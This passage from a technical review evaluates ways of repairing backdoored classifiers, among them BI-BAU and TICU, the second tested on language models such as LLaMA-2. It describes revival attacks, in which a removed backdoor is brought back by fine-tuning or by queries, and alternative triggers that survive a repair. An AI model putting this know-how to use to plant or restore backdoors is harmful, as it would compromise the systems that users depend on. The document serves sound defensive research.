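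An error the attacker chooses may do far more harm than an ordinary one. Ordinary errors occur on whichever images are difficult, and many are harmless. The attacker chooses when the error happens and which wrong answer the classifier gives, such as the name of an employee with access to a building, and can try again after a failure. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the repair prevents more harm than it causes once about one image in 12,900 carries the trigger.

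The defender also may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Repairing a clean model lowers its accuracy with no benefit. If the model has a backdoor with probability *q*, and repair lowers accuracy by the same amount either way, then *q* × *p* has to exceed 0.8 per cent for repair to be worthwhile. Where one model in twenty has a backdoor and all errors are equally harmful, attackers would have to trigger it on 15 per cent of the images. Running a detector first helps because it raises *q* for the models the defender then repairs.

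### The control for fine-tuning

Some models are more accurate after repair than before. GangSweep's CIFAR-10 model, for example, gained almost nine points. Extra training on clean images can raise accuracy whether or not it removes a backdoor, so the gain has to be compared with a control.

The control is a copy of the same backdoored model, fine-tuned on the same images with the same settings, but without the generated triggers. The defender replaces each stamped image with its unstamped version, so both copies get the same amount of training. The defender then tests both copies on images not used for fine-tuning or for choosing settings. Otherwise, their accuracy may partly reflect memorization of the images.

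Suppose a model starts at 82 per cent accuracy, the control reaches 90 and the repaired copy reaches 89. A paper that reports only the starting and repaired figures would show a gain of seven points, although the triggers lowered accuracy by one point relative to the control. The same comparison works for the ASR. If it falls from 99 to 60 per cent in the control and to 2 per cent in the repaired copy, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 39 points of the reduction and the triggers for the other 58.

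Neural Cleanse's experiments included such a control, but the published repairs for DeepInspect and GangSweep did not.

A low ASR from a single run can be luck, so one run of each defence may not be enough. In *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran each defence ten times on a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half.

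### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

When a network learns a new task, it often gets worse at earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it, but Zhu and colleagues (a different team from GangSweep's) use it to remove backdoors. They treat the model as having learned the ordinary task first and the backdoor second. The repair is then a third task, meant to make the model forget only the backdoor.

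They measure forgetting by the change in the model's outputs. With *f_c* as the model before it learned the backdoor and *f_u* as the repaired one, the forgetting on a set of images *X* is

$$\Delta(X) = \sum_{x\in X}\big(f_u(x)-f_c(x)\big)^2$$

Unlearning is complete if the repaired model treats both clean and triggered images exactly as the clean model would. This is much stricter than requiring a low attack success rate (ASR).

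To find out what kind of training achieves this, they assume that the outputs change linearly with the weights, an approximation from the theory of very wide networks. Under this assumption, learning the backdoor moved the weights in some direction, and the repair should push them back along that direction while staying at right angles to the direction of the ordinary task.

An exact reversal of the backdoor would restore the clean model, whatever the angle between the backdoor's direction and the ordinary one. But the defender has to estimate both the direction and the distance, so the repair may go too far. Overshooting does no harm to ordinary accuracy if the two directions are at right angles, but at 60 degrees, half of any overshoot falls along the ordinary direction.

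The theory is weakest for the attacks that are hardest to remove. A model trained on poisoned data learns the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and Zhu and colleagues justify treating them as separate stages by assuming that the two tasks are orthogonal. They acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for some attacks, including several clean-label ones. They support it with experiments, but the derivation is better read as a guide to designing a method than as a guarantee.

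Their method, BI-BAU, has no generator. For each clean image, it searches for a small change that makes the backdoored model choose the target class while the model under repair keeps the true label. The search also favours changes that shift the network's features in the estimated backdoor direction. BI-BAU then trains the model on the altered images with

$$L = \ell\big(y,\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + \frac{\gamma_1}{1+d^{\top}F_u d} + \gamma_2\, d^{\top}F_c\, d, \qquad d=\theta_b-\theta$$

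in addition to the ordinary loss on clean images. Here δ is the change to the image and *d* is the distance the weights have moved from the backdoored model's weights θ_b. The matrices *F_c* and *F_u* measure how much each weight matters for clean and altered images. The last term discourages changes to weights that clean images depend on, much as BAERASER's penalty does. The middle term rewards changes to weights that the altered images depend on. A second version of BI-BAU works without knowing the target class.

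### Bringing a backdoor back

A repaired model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still contain enough of the backdoor for an attacker to revive it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two existing attacks. One briefly fine-tunes the repaired model on data that includes a few poisoned images. The other only queries the model and adjusts each image based on the outputs. They report that both attacks largely fail on clean models, so a high success rate on a repaired model suggests that part of the original backdoor remains.

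The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Each defence used 5 per cent of the clean training data. SAU is another adversarial unlearning method. PAM uses triggers generated by BTI-DBF to repair the model and is designed to prevent the backdoor's revival. BI-BAU is the version that is not given the target class.

| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | ASR after fine-tuning attack (%) | ASR after query attack (%) |
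|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – | – |
| Real triggers | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |

BTI-DBF and PAM both use a generator, so their results are direct evidence that repairs based on generated triggers can leave a backdoor that is easy to revive. Zhu and colleagues did not test DeepInspect, MESA or GangSweep. These three defenses train the model on stamped images with true labels, as the repair with real triggers does, but their triggers are less accurate, so they probably leave at least as much of the backdoor behind as that repair did.

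The 10.04 per cent for real triggers also covers a wide range of results. Against Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, fine-tuning brought the ASR back to 70.8 per cent after a repair with the attacker's own trigger, so recovering the trigger perfectly would not have solved the problem in this case. BI-BAU held the ASR for the same attack to 11.6 per cent.

BTI-DBF's initial ASR is less certain than it appears in the table, because Zhu and colleagues report 82.6 per cent for the blended pattern in these experiments but 5.6 per cent in an earlier comparison with the same dataset and architecture. With the lower figure, BTI-DBF's average would be about 18 per cent.

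BI-BAU reduced accuracy by 6.1 points. By the break-even calculation above, about 6 per cent of images would have to carry the trigger before the repair's benefit outweighed this loss, assuming all errors are equally harmful and nobody tries to revive the backdoor.

An ablation on four attacks measured the effect of the added terms. Plain adversarial training left an ASR of 5.3 per cent and an accuracy of 85.1 per cent, while the full method reached 1.6 and 84.2 per cent. The difference was much larger after the fine-tuning attack, which raised the ASR to 65.7 per cent for the plain version and 5.5 per cent for the full one. With only the terms that protect accuracy, accuracy was 87.1 per cent and the ASR after the fine-tuning attack was 74.6 per cent. With only the terms that remove the backdoor, the figures were 80.8 and 6.8 per cent.

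Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations, using a coefficient that is lower the less a repaired model resembles the backdoored one. They take BI-BAU's low scores as confirmation that the backdoor is gone. But over the seven attacks they list, SAU's average is almost the same (0.12, against 0.11 for BI-BAU), even though fine-tuning revived most of the backdoors in models repaired with SAU and few in those repaired with BI-BAU. The coefficient does not seem to detect the residue that lets fine-tuning revive a backdoor.

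Against attacks designed to make the backdoor's features resemble those of the target class, BI-BAU still reduced the ASR to 6 per cent on average, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to 74.8 per cent. This raises the break-even share to about 18 per cent. An attacker who cannot prevent the backdoor's removal may therefore still be able to ensure that removing it greatly reduces accuracy.

### When the trigger starts to cause a different error

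A low ASR can also hide a trigger that now pushes images into some other wrong class. Repairs that use gradient ascent on the attacker's label are especially prone to this, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain for text classifiers. If *p_k* is the probability of class *k* and *z_k* its logit, the gradient of the loss for the target class *t* is

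$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = p_t-1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k\neq t)$$

Moving up this gradient lowers the target's logit and raises every other class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. If a triggered input gets 0.90 for the target, 0.08 for some other wrong class and 0.02 for the true one, the other wrong class's logit rises four times as fast as the true one's. The classifier is then likely to predict that wrong class once the target is no longer the top class.

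BAERASER also applies gradient ascent to triggered images, and its loss does not use their true labels. It could therefore have the same problem, though Chapagain and colleagues did not test image classifiers. Patching is less likely to have it because it trains the model to give triggered images their true labels. Accuracy on triggered images would settle the question, but the published patching results for DeepInspect and GangSweep do not include it.

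Chapagain and colleagues' alternative, TICU, makes the model respond to a text with the trigger as it responds to the same text without it:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rep}} + \lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_b\rVert_2^2$$

*L*_clean is the usual loss on clean texts. *L*_pred compares the two lists of class probabilities, using the KL divergence in both directions. *L*_rep is one minus the cosine similarity of the network's internal representations, so it is zero when they point the same way. The last term keeps the network's weights near their original values. The three coefficients are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. Despite its name, TICU does not push unrelated texts apart the way contrastive methods usually do. A model that gave every text the same answer would reduce *L*_pred and *L*_rep to zero, and only *L*_clean prevents this.

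TICU estimates the trigger from training examples that a clustering method flags as suspicious. A defender who has only the finished image classifier has no such examples. Generated triggers could replace them in the loss, but nobody has reported this combination.

The experiments covered 45 settings, combining five language models, three datasets and three attacks. The main measure was the difference in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and one retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU had a smaller difference than the strongest rival in each setting in 30 of the 45. It beat that rival in only 17 settings on the share of texts that the trigger still sent to the target class.

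One setting shows why the two measures disagree. LLaMA-2 was used to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. After repair with a rival method, the trigger sent only 6 per cent of the other class's reviews to the target class, but accuracy on all triggered reviews was 67 per cent. If the two classes are about equally common, roughly 60 per cent of the target class's own reviews must have been mislabelled, which means the trigger was now pushing reviews away from the target class. After repair with TICU, the trigger still sent 20 per cent of the other class's reviews to the target class, but accuracy on triggered reviews was 79 per cent, the same as for the retrained model. The rival's results varied greatly over three runs, so one bad run may have heavily affected its average.

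TICU did not always work. With Mistral on news articles, the same kind of trigger left accuracy at 47 per cent, compared with 79 per cent after retraining. In the ablation, removing the term that keeps the weights near those of the backdoored model made the backdoor stronger, raising the share sent to the target from 9 to 41 per cent in one setting. This is puzzling, because removing the term would seem more likely to weaken the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues say that the term stabilises training, but they do not test this explanation.

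### Alternative triggers after repair

Research on MESA found that a backdoored model responds to a whole family of patterns. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad and colleagues, tests whether such patterns still work after a repair has disabled the original trigger. It searches for small changes to each image that make the network predict the target class and shift its features in the same direction as the original trigger does.

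They first repaired CIFAR-10 models with BAN and with Neural Attention Distillation. After BAN, the original triggers worked 9 to 21 per cent of the time, but the alternative patterns worked 74 to 87 per cent of the time. After Neural Attention Distillation, the ranges were 8 to 10 per cent for the original triggers and 63 to 85 per cent for the alternatives. The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate for alternatives after repair, over 90 per cent.

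Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on images that carried the attacker's real trigger and their true labels, which is equivalent to patching with a perfectly recovered trigger. The original trigger mostly stopped working, except when it differed from image to image, but alternative patterns often remained highly effective. This is most relevant to DeepInspect, MESA and GangSweep, though the experiments included none of them. MESA might do better because it patches with many patterns instead of one, but its patterns are small and fixed, while the alternatives can change any pixel and differ for every image.

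The results do not show how much of this is due to the backdoor. Small changes computed for a particular image can often make an ordinary classifier predict a chosen class too. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers have no effect on clean models, but they do not report running their search for alternative triggers on those models. Moving the features in the backdoor's direction does not settle the question either, because that direction raises the target class's score, which any successful change must do.

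One of their own tests suggests ordinary vulnerability. When they searched for small changes that would cause any error, the backdoored models predicted the target class less often than most others. If the backdoor had made that class unusually easy to reach, it should have come up more often. They did not run the same search on a clean model after the same fine-tuning, which would have served as a control. The revival experiments by Zhu and colleagues did include clean models, so they are better evidence that repaired models retain part of the backdoor.

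Abad and colleagues then tried patching with the alternative patterns. For three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, those same patterns still worked more than 95 per cent of the time afterwards. GangSweep also generates a mask for each image, but its patching worked on CIFAR-10, probably because the masks resembled each other and what the model learned from some images carried over to the rest. The alternative patterns may have had too little in common for the learning to carry over.

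### What researchers measure

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 65 per cent of the papers at AI conferences reported an attack success rate, but only 48 per cent reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80 and 39 per cent. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. Even papers that mention a loss of accuracy may not quantify it. PureVQ-GAN's ablation, for example, gives no figure for the accuracy lost without the discriminator.

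A low ASR means little if the model can no longer classify clean images accurately. In the survey's own experiments on CIFAR-100, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the defence AIBD reduced the ASR to 0.1 per cent but left the models with a clean accuracy of 2.9 per cent.

The survey also applied defences to CIFAR-100 models with no backdoor. Accuracy, averaged over four architectures, was 39.6 per cent after I-BAU and 68.3 per cent after Neural Attention Distillation. BadExpert, which stopped few attacks, left it at 82.4 per cent, probably close to the accuracy without any defence. In the break-even calculation, a loss of about 40 points on a clean model would rule out I-BAU unless the defender was almost certain of a backdoor and expected frequent attacks.

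Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. In its designers' own tests, I-BAU lost only one to three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no triggered images to tune on, so the results with default settings may be close to what that defender would get.

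Dataset size mattered even more. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, both I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation severely reduced accuracy on every architecture. Only Metasift kept accuracy high, between 66 and 80 per cent, with an ASR of at most 1 per cent, and it works on the training data before the model exists. The survey did not test DeepInspect, MESA or GangSweep. Their published repairs used smaller datasets or, in DeepInspect's case, a single 1,000-class model, so the ImageNet-1K results suggest that they may also lose accuracy at that scale but do not show that they do.

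About 58 per cent of the surveyed papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Only about 5 per cent reported how long the defence takes to run.
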